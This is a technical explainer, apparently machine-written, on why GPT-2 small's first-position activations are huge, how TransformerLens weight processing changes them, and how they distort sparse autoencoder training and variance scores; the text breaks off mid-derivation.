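# Handling beginning-of-sequence outliers when training sparse autoencoders and analysing GPT-2

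## Why the first position in GPT-2 has extreme activations

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version, GPT-2 small, has about 124 million parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its output, often use it as a test case because it is public and takes little compute to run. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild GPT-2's internal activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. They hope each direction represents something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

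In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the activation vector at the first position of every sequence is tens of times longer than the vectors at other positions, whatever the text. SAE training minimises squared error, so a vector fifty times longer than the others contributes about 2,500 times as much to the loss at the same relative error. The vector also gets in the way of other methods that read or edit activations. Anyone who trains an SAE on GPT-2 therefore has to decide whether to keep, drop or rescale the first position, and the right choice depends partly on where the vector comes from and what information it holds.

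### The residual stream, layer normalization and attention

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, the token embedding. It then adds a learned vector of the same size, the positional embedding, which depends only on the token's position in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

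Twelve blocks follow, numbered here from 0 to 11. Each block has an attention layer with twelve heads, then a feed-forward network (MLP) that processes every position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. In the notation of *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), the attention update is xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ), where hᵢⱼ is the output of head j in layer i. A large number that one block adds therefore stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative.

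Every attention layer and every MLP receives a normalized copy of the stream. For the 768 numbers x₁ to x₇₆₈ at one position, layer normalization computes

LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ, with σ = √( (1/768) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² )

where μ is the mean of the 768 numbers, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Because of the division by σ, doubling the length of x changes practically nothing in what the next component computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) draws the consequence that size in the residual stream is close to free in the forward pass: the next block responds to the direction of the vector far more than to its length. A coordinate can grow very large without upsetting the model.

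Layer normalization changes what later layers receive at the first position. If one coordinate is enormous, it almost entirely determines the standard deviation σ, and dividing by σ pushes the other 767 coordinates towards zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this effect in two larger models, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. After normalization, only the outlier coordinates stood out, and two different tokens that both had outliers ended up with extremely similar vectors.

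Attention moves information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the normalized stream at each position, using learned matrices and bias vectors. The score from position i to position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to position i. GPT-2 also applies a causal mask, so position i can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

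An attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something. Many language models place much of the weight on one position, usually the first, regardless of its content. This position is called an attention sink.

### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one point in the model and computes a longer list of coefficients z, most of them zero. Leaving aside a fixed centring step, the two halves of the network are

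z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc) and x̂ = b + Dz

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is one learned direction, and that direction together with its coefficient makes up a feature. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their GPT-2 SAEs 3,072 features, four for every coordinate of the residual stream.

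The older training objective adds a sparsity term to the squared error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients, and the constant λ sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest coefficients for each input, sets the rest to zero, and minimises only the squared error. Delisle and Tan used k = 64. Both methods average the error over the positions in the training batch, without adjusting for some vectors being much longer than others.

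### How large the outlier is, and which coordinates carry it

Sun and colleagues coined the term massive activation for a single number in the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. They grouped a range of language models by where massive activations occur. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations appear at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. GPT-2 is in the group that has them only at the starting token.

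*The curious case of the BOS token* (Dial, 2025), a walkthrough of GPT-2 small's internals on short prompts, gives the most direct numbers for that model. At the first position, coordinate 447 of the residual stream reaches about 3,000, while activations at later positions are typically about 100 times smaller. The norm at the first position is therefore at least about 3,000. It is probably not much more, because Dial found that layer normalization scales the coordinate down by a factor of roughly 100. If that coordinate supplied all of the vector's length, the standard deviation used in layer normalization would be 3,000/√768, or about 108. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports two more outlier coordinates, 138 and 378.

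Delisle and Tan's data allow a comparison of whole vectors. They took 9,811 activations from the middle of GPT-2 small, using 128 short sequences, and found that PC1, the direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for 96.66% of the variance, but 3.89% when they left out the first positions. Because only 128 of the 9,811 vectors came from first positions, a share as high as 96.66% requires the first-position vector to lie about 47 times as far from the mean of the other vectors as those vectors typically do. Their run with sequences of up to 512 tokens implies the same ratio. If the first-position vector has a length of about 3,000, the other vectors typically lie about 65 from their mean. These are rough estimates, but they agree in scale with Dial's, which come from a different measurement.

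Dial followed coordinate 447 through every attention layer and MLP and traced its sudden increase to the MLP in layer 2 (the third block if the count starts at 0), after which the value persists. Timkey and van Schijndel, cited by Sun and colleagues, had earlier found magnitudes of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's penultimate layer. Sun and colleagues plotted activations layer by layer in several model families, including GPT-2, and found that massive activations emerge in the early layers, stay roughly constant through most of the model and disappear in the last layer. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the last block must add roughly the negative of what the early MLP added. The outlier should therefore be far smaller for an SAE on the final block's output than for one on block 6's output.

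End-of-text tokens are an exception to the rule that only the starting token is affected. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ in GPT-2 small with fixed constants, which he estimated from 16 prompts of web text. Because σ tends to be much larger at the first position, he gave that position its own constant. He had to do the same for end-of-text tokens at any position, but only in the normalization that feeds the value vectors. This exception matters for training data because GPT-2's end-of-text token separates documents, so a dataset that packs several documents into one sequence will contain some of these tokens in the middle.

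### How GPT-2 builds the sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues give the most detailed account of where the massive activations come from and why later positions attend to them. Their account starts with p₀, the positional embedding of the first position.

The first position's effective positional encoding is defined as MLP(p₀) + p₀, where p₀ is its positional embedding and MLP is block 0's MLP layer. Most coordinates of this vector are near zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

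Separating position from token is a good approximation but not exact, because in the real model p₀ is already mixed with the token embedding when it enters the MLP, and the MLP is not linear. One test of the approximation is the difference between the MLP's outputs on real tokens with and without the positional embedding. At the first position, this difference points in almost the same direction as the effective positional encoding, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Including block 0's attention layer and normalization lowers the median similarity to 0.76.

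The next step concerns the attention scores in later blocks. Without the constant divisor, the score from position i to position j is

sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q + b_Q) · (xⱼW_K + b_K)

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and b_Q and b_K their biases. Multiplying this out gives four products. The two that contain b_K have the same value for every j, so the softmax cancels them. The product of xᵢW_Q and xⱼW_K compares the contents of the two positions. That leaves

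Δⱼ = b_Q · (xⱼW_K)

which depends on the position that receives attention and not at all on the position that gives it. A position with a large Δ starts with an advantage from every later position at once, whatever the text says.

Ran-Milo and colleagues measured Δ in every head of blocks 3 to 10, leaving out the first three blocks and the last because sinks are weaker there. The values at the first position were far higher than those at other positions, and the two distributions were clearly separate. The difference arises because the learned weights align: W_K projects the first position's effective positional encoding in much the same direction as b_Q across these heads, while the projected encodings of all other positions point away from b_Q. The combined weight that b_Q and W_K place on a coordinate is also systematically larger for the three massive coordinates than for the rest.

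Dial found compatible evidence by examining the queries. On one short prompt, Dial slightly scaled up coordinate 447 at the first position, just after normalization. From layer 4 onwards, this increased attention to that position in 99.9% of cases across heads and later positions, and nearly all queries had a positive dot product with the key weights for coordinate 447. One prompt is thin evidence, although the queries aligned similarly on a longer one.

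The two accounts disagree about which MLP matters most. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to the MLP in block 0 and say that later MLPs treat the positional signal similarly but more weakly. Dial attributes the rise of coordinate 447 to the MLP in layer 2. Perhaps block 0 sets up the pattern of outlier coordinates, and layer 2 detects that pattern and amplifies it. That would reconcile the measurements, but neither work tests it. In two other models, a single early MLP does produce the jump. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) located it in the second layer of Llama-3-8B, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) located it in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B.

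### What happens when parts of the circuit are missing

A match between weights is only a correlation, so Ran-Milo and colleagues also changed the model and measured the effect on the sink. They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each: 100 ordinary English sentences from SST-2, 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 100 programming tasks from HumanEval. They measured the sink as the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of the input to the first position, over all heads in blocks 3 to 10. A head that attended evenly to all available positions would score about 0.034.

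| Change to GPT-2 small | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| First positional embedding replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| Effective positional encodings of the first two positions swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw positional embeddings of the first two positions swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
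| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| All positional embeddings removed | 0.099 |
| Key weights set to zero for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
| Key weights set to zero for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Two of these results indicate that GPT-2's attention sink depends on the first position's positional embedding rather than on the token there. When the first token's embedding was set to zero, the model received only the positional embedding at index 0, and the sink was almost as strong as before (0.561 against 0.563). When the token was left alone but given the positional embedding of the second position, the sink vanished, and the first position received less attention than it would if attention were spread evenly.

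In GPT-2, an ordinary word at index 0 becomes a sink just as a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token does. GPT-2's tokenizer does not add a BOS token by default, but some software prepends the end-of-text token to serve as one. Ordinary words at index 0 do not act as sinks in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan found that the dominance of the first principal component largely goes away when the software adds no BOS token.

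At the output of block 0's MLP, swapping the MLP-processed signals of the first two positions reduced attention to the first position to the level expected if attention were spread evenly, while swapping the raw embeddings had almost no effect. The later blocks evidently respond to the positional embedding as transformed by the MLP.

Other rows show the account is incomplete. With the query bias gone, the first position still receives about seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, and zeroing the key weights of the three massive coordinates removes only about a third of the baseline. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that there must be secondary contributors, which they did not identify. Skipping all the MLPs is also an imprecise test because it disrupts everything else the model does.

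The circuit is specific to GPT-2. The paper notes that sinks still develop in models without query biases, in models without MLPs and in models without positional embeddings. It concludes that a remedy aimed at one component will work only in a model whose sink uses that component.

### The first position depends on the first token alone

Because of the causal mask, the first-position vector at every layer depends only on the first token. The first position has no earlier positions to attend to, so every attention head there gives its whole weight, exactly 1, to that position itself. The MLP and layer normalization never mix positions. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each layer has at most 50,257 possible first-position vectors.

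If the software puts the same BOS token in front of every text, the first position has only one possible vector at each layer. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) confirms this in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using eight prompts that began with the same BOS token and then differed. At layer 5, the norm at the first position was 593.68 in the Llama model and 265.00 in the Mistral model, and the standard deviation across prompts was 0.00 at every layer listed. These measurements are not from GPT-2, but the reasoning depends only on the causal mask, which GPT-2 also has.

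Without a BOS token, index 0 holds the first token of the text, and the vector there varies with that token. The variation is probably small relative to the vector's length, because the largest part of the vector comes from the positional embedding, which is the same for every text. Sun and colleagues found similarly small variation in LLaMA2-13B, which also has massive activations only at the starting token. Over 100 sequences, its largest activation averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1%. In GPT-2, information about the first token itself must mostly be in the coordinates without massive activations, which layer normalization divides by about 100 before any later component uses them.

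### What the sink is thought to do

The common explanation is that a head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add, because its attention weights must sum to one. Attending to ordinary tokens would mix unwanted content into the current position. Dial presents this explanation as a hypothesis from earlier work and observes that the value vectors at the first position are unusually small in the middle layers, so a head attending there writes little.

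Sun and colleagues interpret the same sink behaviour as a constant bias, not quite a null operation, because they found that the tokens with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B contribute nearly the same vector to every later position. They then trained three small GPT-2 models from scratch on about two billion tokens each: a standard one, one with a learnable sink token at the start of every sequence, and one with an extra learned key and value in each head that belonged to no token. All three reached the same validation score. In the third model, most of the attention went to the extra keys and values, and massive activations did not develop.

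This is good evidence that GPT-2 develops massive activations to create a sink, but weaker evidence about why a sink helps. Massive activations still appeared when the added key and value were fixed at zero, so that attending to the added slot contributed nothing. This counts somewhat against the simplest version of the explanation, that a head only needs somewhere to attend that contributes nothing. However, a key of zero also fixes the added slot's score at zero, so a head cannot raise it.

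Ran-Milo and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what the sink is useful for. GPT-2 small also does not appear to depend heavily on the large component itself. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of the MLP in block 2, average next-token loss fell slightly, from 3.929 to 3.913. A corresponding edit in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910.

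## What folding layer normalization changes when GPT-2 is loaded

Many researchers load GPT-2 with TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for reading and editing a model's activations. Until version 3, the library's standard loading function changed GPT-2's weights. The changed model gives every next token the same probability as the original, but some of its internal vectors differ. None of the changes removes the outlier at the first position, but one alters the whole residual stream, so an SAE trained on one version of the model can fail on the other.

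### Folding the scale and shift

In GPT-2, a weight matrix follows every layer normalization. In an attention layer these are the query, key and value matrices, and in an MLP it is the first of its two matrices. After the last block it is the unembedding, which turns the final residual vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Let W be the matrix and c its bias, and write n = (x − μ)/σ for the residual vector after centring and division. Then

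LN(x)W + c = (γ ⊙ n + β)W + c = n(diag(γ)W) + (c + βW)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The learned scale γ and shift β can therefore move into the next layer:

W_eff = diag(γ)W and c_eff = c + βW

Folding multiplies row i of the matrix by γᵢ and adds the constant βW to the bias. The derivation in *further comments*, a set of notes from the TransformerLens project, adds one more simplification. Because the coordinates of n always sum to zero, adding the same number to every entry in a column of W_eff doesn't change the output. The library therefore subtracts each column's mean to centre the reading weights.

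As an example, let x = (1, 1, 1, 1, 6) be a residual vector with five coordinates. Its mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the normalized vector is n = (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2). Let γ = (2, 2, 4, 2, 1) and β = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and suppose the next layer has a single output with weights (1, 2, 1, 0, 3) and bias 1.

- Without folding, LN(x) = (0, −1, −2, −1, 3), and the output is 0 − 2 − 2 + 0 + 9 + 1 = 6.
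- With folding, the weights become (2, 4, 4, 0, 3) and the bias becomes 1 + 4 = 5. The output is −1 − 2 − 2 + 0 + 6 + 5 = 6.
- Centring the reading weights subtracts their mean, 2.6, which leaves (−0.6, 1.4, 1.4, −2.6, 0.4). The output is still 6.

Multiplying x by 500 gives (500, 500, 500, 500, 3000). The standard deviation rises to 1,000, n stays the same, and the output is again 6. Both versions of the model have to divide by 2 at one position and by 1,000 at the other. A fixed weight matrix cannot do this, so the folded model still divides by each position's own standard deviation. The large vector also remains in the residual stream, because folding changes only the weights that read from the stream.

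### Centring the weights that write to the stream

Every component that reads the residual stream first subtracts the mean of its 768 coordinates, so the mean never affects the output. TransformerLens uses this fact to remove the mean at its source. It centres the token and positional embeddings, and the output weights and biases of every attention layer and MLP, so that each contribution to the stream has a mean of zero. The residual vector at every position is then the original vector minus its own mean:

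x_centred = x − μ(1, 1, …, 1)

In the example, centring changes (500, 500, 500, 500, 3000) to (−500, −500, −500, −500, 2000). The effect on length is much smaller in GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates. If coordinate 447 is about 3,000 at the first position and the others sum to roughly zero, the mean is 3,000/768, or about 3.9. Centring subtracts 3.9 from every coordinate and shortens the vector from 3,000 to about 2,998.

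Centring the unembedding, a separate step from folding, subtracts the average over the vocabulary from the weights that produce the logits. This shifts every logit at a position by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. Raw logits therefore differ between centred and uncentred copies of GPT-2, but probabilities and loss are the same.

Each head's attention weights sum to one, so its value bias adds the same vector to the output wherever the head attends. A further option in TransformerLens adds these vectors to the attention layer's output bias and sets the value biases to zero.

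| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding γ and β | The weights that read the stream; the normalization's output, which becomes n | Residual vectors, σ, attention weights, logits |
| Centring the reading weights | Those weights only | Every activation |
| Centring the writing weights | Residual vectors and layer outputs, which lose their mean | σ, n, attention weights, logits |
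| Centring the unembedding | All logits at a position, by one shared amount | Logit differences, probabilities, loss |
| Folding the value biases | Value vectors and the outputs of single heads | The attention layer's total output |

These steps can change the meaning of an experiment even when the model's predictions stay the same. Ran-Milo and colleagues weakened GPT-2's attention sink by setting the query bias to zero. In a folded model, the query bias also contains βW_Q, so setting it to zero removes that term too. The length of the value vector at the first position also depends on whether the vector still includes the value bias.

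### What TransformerLens does by default

The defaults depend on which of two loading functions the user calls. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the library's source code, documents the older one, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`. Unless the user turns these options off, it folds layer normalization, centres the unembedding and the weights that write to the residual stream, and folds the value biases. A related function, `from_pretrained_no_processing`, turns them all off. TransformerLens recommends it for 16-bit weights because the processing is mathematically exact but introduces rounding errors at low precision.

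TransformerLens 3 reversed the default. Its migration guide recommends `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers` for new code. This function wraps Hugging Face's GPT-2 implementation and keeps the original weights. To get the older processing, the user has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. Without that call, according to the project's README, activations match Hugging Face's rather than those of the older function.

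Some tools don't work with folded weights. The example code for Tuned Lens, a tool that reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers, loads GPT-2 with folding turned off because the tool applies the final layer normalization itself.

By default, `HookedTransformer` puts a BOS token in front of string input, though the user or a model-specific setting can prevent this. It adds nothing when the input is already a list of token numbers. TransformerLens's stated reason for the default is that heads often use the first position as a sink and lose information about the token there, even in models trained without a BOS token.

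The same sentence can therefore produce two different sequences. If it is passed as a string, the end-of-text token is at index 0 and the first word is at index 1. If it is passed as token numbers from GPT-2's own tokenizer, the first word is at index 0. A script that drops index 0 removes a constant vector from the first sequence but a word of the text from the second.

### Giving an SAE the wrong version of the activations

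Folding does not affect an SAE on the residual stream, because it leaves residual vectors unchanged. Centring the writing weights does affect it, because centring subtracts each vector's mean, μ, from every coordinate. If an SAE is trained on centred vectors and then run on unprocessed ones, every input has an extra μ in each coordinate. In the opposite case, every input lacks the mean that was present in training.

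A script written for version 2 of TransformerLens may run without an error after an update to version 3 and pass uncentred vectors to an SAE that needs centred ones. Centred and uncentred vectors both have 768 coordinates, and version 3 still accepts the older names for the points where it records activations.

The extra mean adds roughly 768μ² to an SAE's squared error at each position. It also shifts each feature's value before the ReLU by μ times the sum of that feature's encoder weights, which can switch some features on or off for reasons unrelated to the text. Training on centred vectors does almost nothing to keep these sums small, because the inputs never vary along the all-ones direction.

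Splicing, which replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the rest of the model, detects only part of this. The next layer normalization subtracts the reconstruction's mean, so an error in the mean alone doesn't affect the prediction, and the loss rises only if the features also change.

An overall variance-explained score can also hide the problem. At the first position, the extra squared error is about 11,700, compared with a squared length of about nine million. If that position dominates the score, the score will hardly change even when the features at ordinary positions are wrong.

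A user can check for a mismatch in three steps:

1. Record a few residual vectors and average the 768 coordinates of each. In a model with centred writing weights, every average is zero up to rounding error.
2. Average the 768 coordinates of the SAE's decoder bias, the vector b in the reconstruction x̂ = b + Dz. If training started b at a typical activation, a value near zero suggests centred training data. This is informative only if the unprocessed activations have a mean clearly different from zero.
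3. Run the SAE on the same tokens with both versions of the model. Compare the number of active features, the reconstruction error and the loss after splicing with the published values, and calculate the first position separately from the others.

The third check is the most reliable because it tests the SAE's behaviour directly. It should include runs with and without a BOS token, since the wrong choice puts a vector at index 0 that is unlike those in the SAE's training data.

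### Which version the released GPT-2 SAEs expect

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released a widely used set of twelve GPT-2 SAEs, one for the residual stream entering each block. Each SAE has 24,576 features. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

These SAEs were most likely trained on centred activations. Bloom's tutorial uses them with TransformerLens, and the published configuration uses TransformerLens names for the recording points. At that time, the library's standard loading function centred the writing weights by default. This evidence is indirect, because a training script can override the default. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*, the public page for the SAE at block 6, lists the dataset and a sequence length of 128 tokens, but not how the weights were processed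 or whether a BOS token was used.

Two features of Bloom's release help determine how to load GPT-2 for a particular SAE. Bloom initialised the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The geometric median of centred vectors is also centred, so the second check above applies. Bloom's code also includes a function that loads the SAE together with the model it was trained on, so the user doesn't have to choose.

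For the third check, Bloom published reference values for each SAE:

| SAE at the input to block | Active features per token | Variance explained | Loss after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 99.15% | 3.32 |
| 6 | 49.68 | 93.90% | 3.44 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 93.30% | 3.57 |

The unmodified model's loss was about 3.3. A correctly matched model should come close to these values on 128-token sequences from OpenWebText.

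SAELens, the library that grew out of Bloom's training code, loads an SAE separately from the language model, so choosing the right SAE does not guarantee the right activations. The user should look for model-loading settings in the SAE's configuration and run the checks if it lists none.

### Versions of GPT-2 without layer normalization

Since folding cannot remove the division by σ, some researchers have retrained GPT-2 to work without it. They replace σ with a fixed number, which makes the whole normalization linear, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The first position is the main obstacle because a constant chosen for ordinary positions would leave its vector tens of times too long at the input to the next layer.

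Heimersheim found that fixing σ everywhere at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair, so he removed the normalizations one by one while fine-tuning the model. He began by giving the first position its own constant. In his best run, he removed the MLP normalizations between steps 200 and 420, then those for queries and keys, then those for values, and the final normalization at step 1,040. He kept the first position's separate constant until step 1,160 of 1,200. The finished model therefore treats all positions alike, but it trained on only about 20 million tokens after that last change.

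Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They used one constant per normalization, the average σ over all positions, with no exception for the first. To keep training stable, they added a penalty at the final normalization:

penalty = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

The target σ̂ is the average standard deviation (σ) over all positions except the first position and end-of-text tokens, which Baroni and colleagues excluded because σ is consistently higher there. They still applied the penalty to every position, so training pushes the first-position vector towards the size of the others.

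A third method removes normalization gradually rather than in steps. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) blended each normalization with a fixed scaling and slowly reduced the normalization's share to zero. They chose the starting scale by least squares, which weights each position by its squared length, so a long first-position vector strongly affects the result. If σ is 40 times larger at the first position of a 1,024-token sequence, including that position raises a plain average of σ by about 4%, but it lowers the least-squares scale to about 40% of the value that suits the other positions, ignoring the learned γ. Later training can correct this because the scaling remains adjustable, but Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to activation outliers as an open question.

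All three methods increase GPT-2 small's next-token loss only slightly. Each row's baseline is a GPT-2 small that had the same kind of fine-tuning but kept its normalization.

| Method | OpenWebText: with → without | The Pile: with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim, best run | 2.966 → 3.000 | 2.850 → 2.900 |
| Baroni and colleagues | 3.013 → 3.080 | 2.851 → 2.885 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues, final normalization kept | 3.013 → 3.058 | 2.851 → 2.838 |
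| Kanavalau and colleagues, all removed | 3.013 → 3.069 | 2.851 → 2.833 |

The Pile is a large mixed collection of text that none of the models were fine-tuned on. Differences in loss of a few hundredths between methods mean little here, because the training schedules differed. Heimersheim estimated that a loss of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. Larger models can also fail in rare cases. The largest model from Baroni and colleagues had a median loss of about 1.1 on The Pile but an average loss of 130, because a tiny share of sequences produced enormous errors.

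The outlier at the first position largely disappears when layer normalization is removed. Baroni and colleagues measured vector lengths in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. With layer normalization, the length at the first position jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without it, the length stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. The fine-tuned model that kept its normalization still had the jump, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the difference. The outlier also largely disappeared in runs without the penalty, so the penalty is not the whole explanation either. Baroni and colleagues attribute the jump in GPT-2 Medium to attention, whereas both accounts of GPT-2 small described earlier attribute it to an MLP, so the mechanism may differ between sizes.

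The attention sink mostly remains when normalization is removed. Baroni and colleagues counted the heads in which the first position receives at least 30% of the attention, and the share fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. A sink therefore doesn't require a very long vector. Heads in the original model depend on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length, so a model without normalization can produce similar keys from a vector of ordinary length.

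Loading these models requires folding. The code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* loads the weights into TransformerLens with folding turned on, then replaces every normalization with a function that returns its input unchanged. Without folding, this replacement would also remove γ and β. The subtraction of the mean also has to be built into the weights, so centring, which is otherwise optional, is required here.

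Models without layer normalization let researchers study GPT-2 with a much smaller outlier, but they are different models from the original. Baroni and colleagues found these models overconfident and recommend caution in using them as stand-ins for the original. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. An SAE trained on the original GPT-2 would also receive activations unlike its training data, most of all at the first position.

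## What happens when a sparse autoencoder is trained on all positions

The simplest way to train an SAE on GPT-2 is to give it activations from every position and treat them alike. The SAE then learns to reconstruct the first-position vector almost perfectly, which makes its overall score excellent but a poor measure of how well it reconstructs the other positions. With a TopK objective, most of the features that appear most important also differ between training runs.

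### How one position dominates the squared error

Take a sequence of 128 tokens in which the first-position vector has length R and each of the other 127 vectors has length r. The first position's share of the total squared length is

share = R² / (R² + 127r²)

If R is 3,000 and r is 100, the first position's share is 9,000,000/10,270,000, or 88%. Measurements from GPT-2 small suggest an even larger share. SAE training often begins by subtracting the mean activation, so the share depends on each vector's distance from the mean. Ordinary vectors typically lie about 65 from the mean, and with r = 65 the first position's share is 94%.

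The share also depends on text length. Delisle and Tan used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and processed each text entry separately. Many entries were short, so very long vectors made up 1.40% of their test tokens, or about one in 71. With 70 ordinary vectors for each very long one, instead of 127, the formula gives 97%, which agrees with the 96.85% of variance they measured along PC1. In a full 1,024-token sequence, the share would be about 68%.

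These shares describe the loss early in training, when the SAE reconstructs every position about equally badly. The gradient is just as unbalanced. For the decoder matrix D, the gradient of the squared error at one position is

−2(x − x̂)zᵀ

At the same relative error, the error x − x̂ and the coefficients z grow in proportion to the length of the input, so a vector 46 times longer than the others produces a gradient about 2,100 times larger. Delisle and Tan's batches held 4,096 activations, of which about 57 would have been outliers. Early in training, those 57 contribute about 30 times as much to the gradient as the other 4,039 combined. Delisle and Tan trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight using the gradient of the whole batch, so it does not restore the balance between positions.

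By the end of training, the outliers contribute almost none of the error. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, the squared error outside PC1 averaged 247 for very long vectors and 576 for ordinary ones. Because the long vectors are rare, they account for only about 0.6% of this error. An error of 247 is also tiny next to their squared length of nine million, whereas 576 is about 14% of an ordinary vector's variance outside PC1. The first position therefore dominates the loss only early in training, though it continues to dominate the variance that the score divides by.

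### How the score hides errors at other positions

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. Delisle and Tan split it into two parts. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and let e = x − x̂ be the error at one position. The part of e along v is perpendicular to the rest of e, so their squared lengths add up:

‖e‖² = (v·e)² + ‖e − (v·e)v‖²

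The variance splits in the same way. Let w be PC1's share of it. Averaging over positions and dividing by the total variance gives

FVU_total = w · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) · FVU_content

Here FVU_PC1 is the error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, and FVU_content is the same ratio for all other directions together. An SAE that rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly has an FVU_PC1 close to zero. The first term then disappears, and

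FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1/(1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is 0.9685, so content FVU should be about 31.7 times total FVU, since 1/(1 − 0.9685) ≈ 31.7. On 200,000 test tokens, Delisle and Tan measured a total FVU of 0.0044 and a content FVU of 0.1406, a ratio of 31.7. The SAE explains 99.6% of the variance overall but only 86% of the variance outside PC1.

A smaller validation sample gave nearly the same ratio, about 31, and Delisle and Tan also scored its ordinary positions separately:

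| Positions scored | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0043 | 0.1365 |
| Ordinary positions only | 0.0944 | 0.1359 |

The same SAEs look about 22 times worse by total FVU when the score leaves out the outliers, while content FVU hardly changes.

Even on ordinary positions, total FVU is lower than content FVU, probably because its calculation measures variance from the training mean, which includes the outliers. If 1.4% of the vectors lie 3,000 away along PC1, they move the mean by about 42 in that direction. This adds about 1,760 to every ordinary vector's squared distance from the mean, on top of roughly 4,100 outside PC1. The added distance is 30% of the total and is easy to reconstruct because it is the same at every ordinary position. It would therefore lower the score by 30%, which almost exactly matches the difference between content FVU (0.1359) and total FVU (0.0944).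 When ordinary positions are scored separately, recomputing the mean from those positions alone would avoid this effect.

A content FVU of 14% is a reasonable result for an SAE of this size. Delisle and Tan compared it with principal component analysis, the method that yields PC1. Reconstructing each token from PC1 and its best 64 other components left 36% of the content variance unexplained, compared with 14% for an SAE with 64 active features. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's next-token loss from 3.958 to 4.038.

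Total FVU can still rank SAEs correctly if they all reconstruct PC1 well and are compared on the same activations, because the ratio 1/(1 − w) is then the same for all. In one GPT-2 experiment, halving the number of features raised total FVU from 0.0068 to 0.0080 and content FVU from 0.149 to 0.176, an 18% increase in both. Comparisons of total FVU across datasets or sequence lengths are unreliable. With longer sequences, first positions make up a smaller share of the data, so w falls and total FVU rises even if the SAE reconstructs ordinary positions equally well.

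### Why a TopK SAE has no unique way to rebuild PC1

The other problem is with the features the SAE learns. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but does not penalize the size of their coefficients. It could reconstruct the outlier with one feature pointing exactly along PC1, or with many combinations of features that point only partly along it.

Delisle and Tan prove this for an input that lies entirely along v, so that x = av for some number a. Choose any unit vector u perpendicular to v and any angle θ between 0° and 90°, and define two decoder directions:

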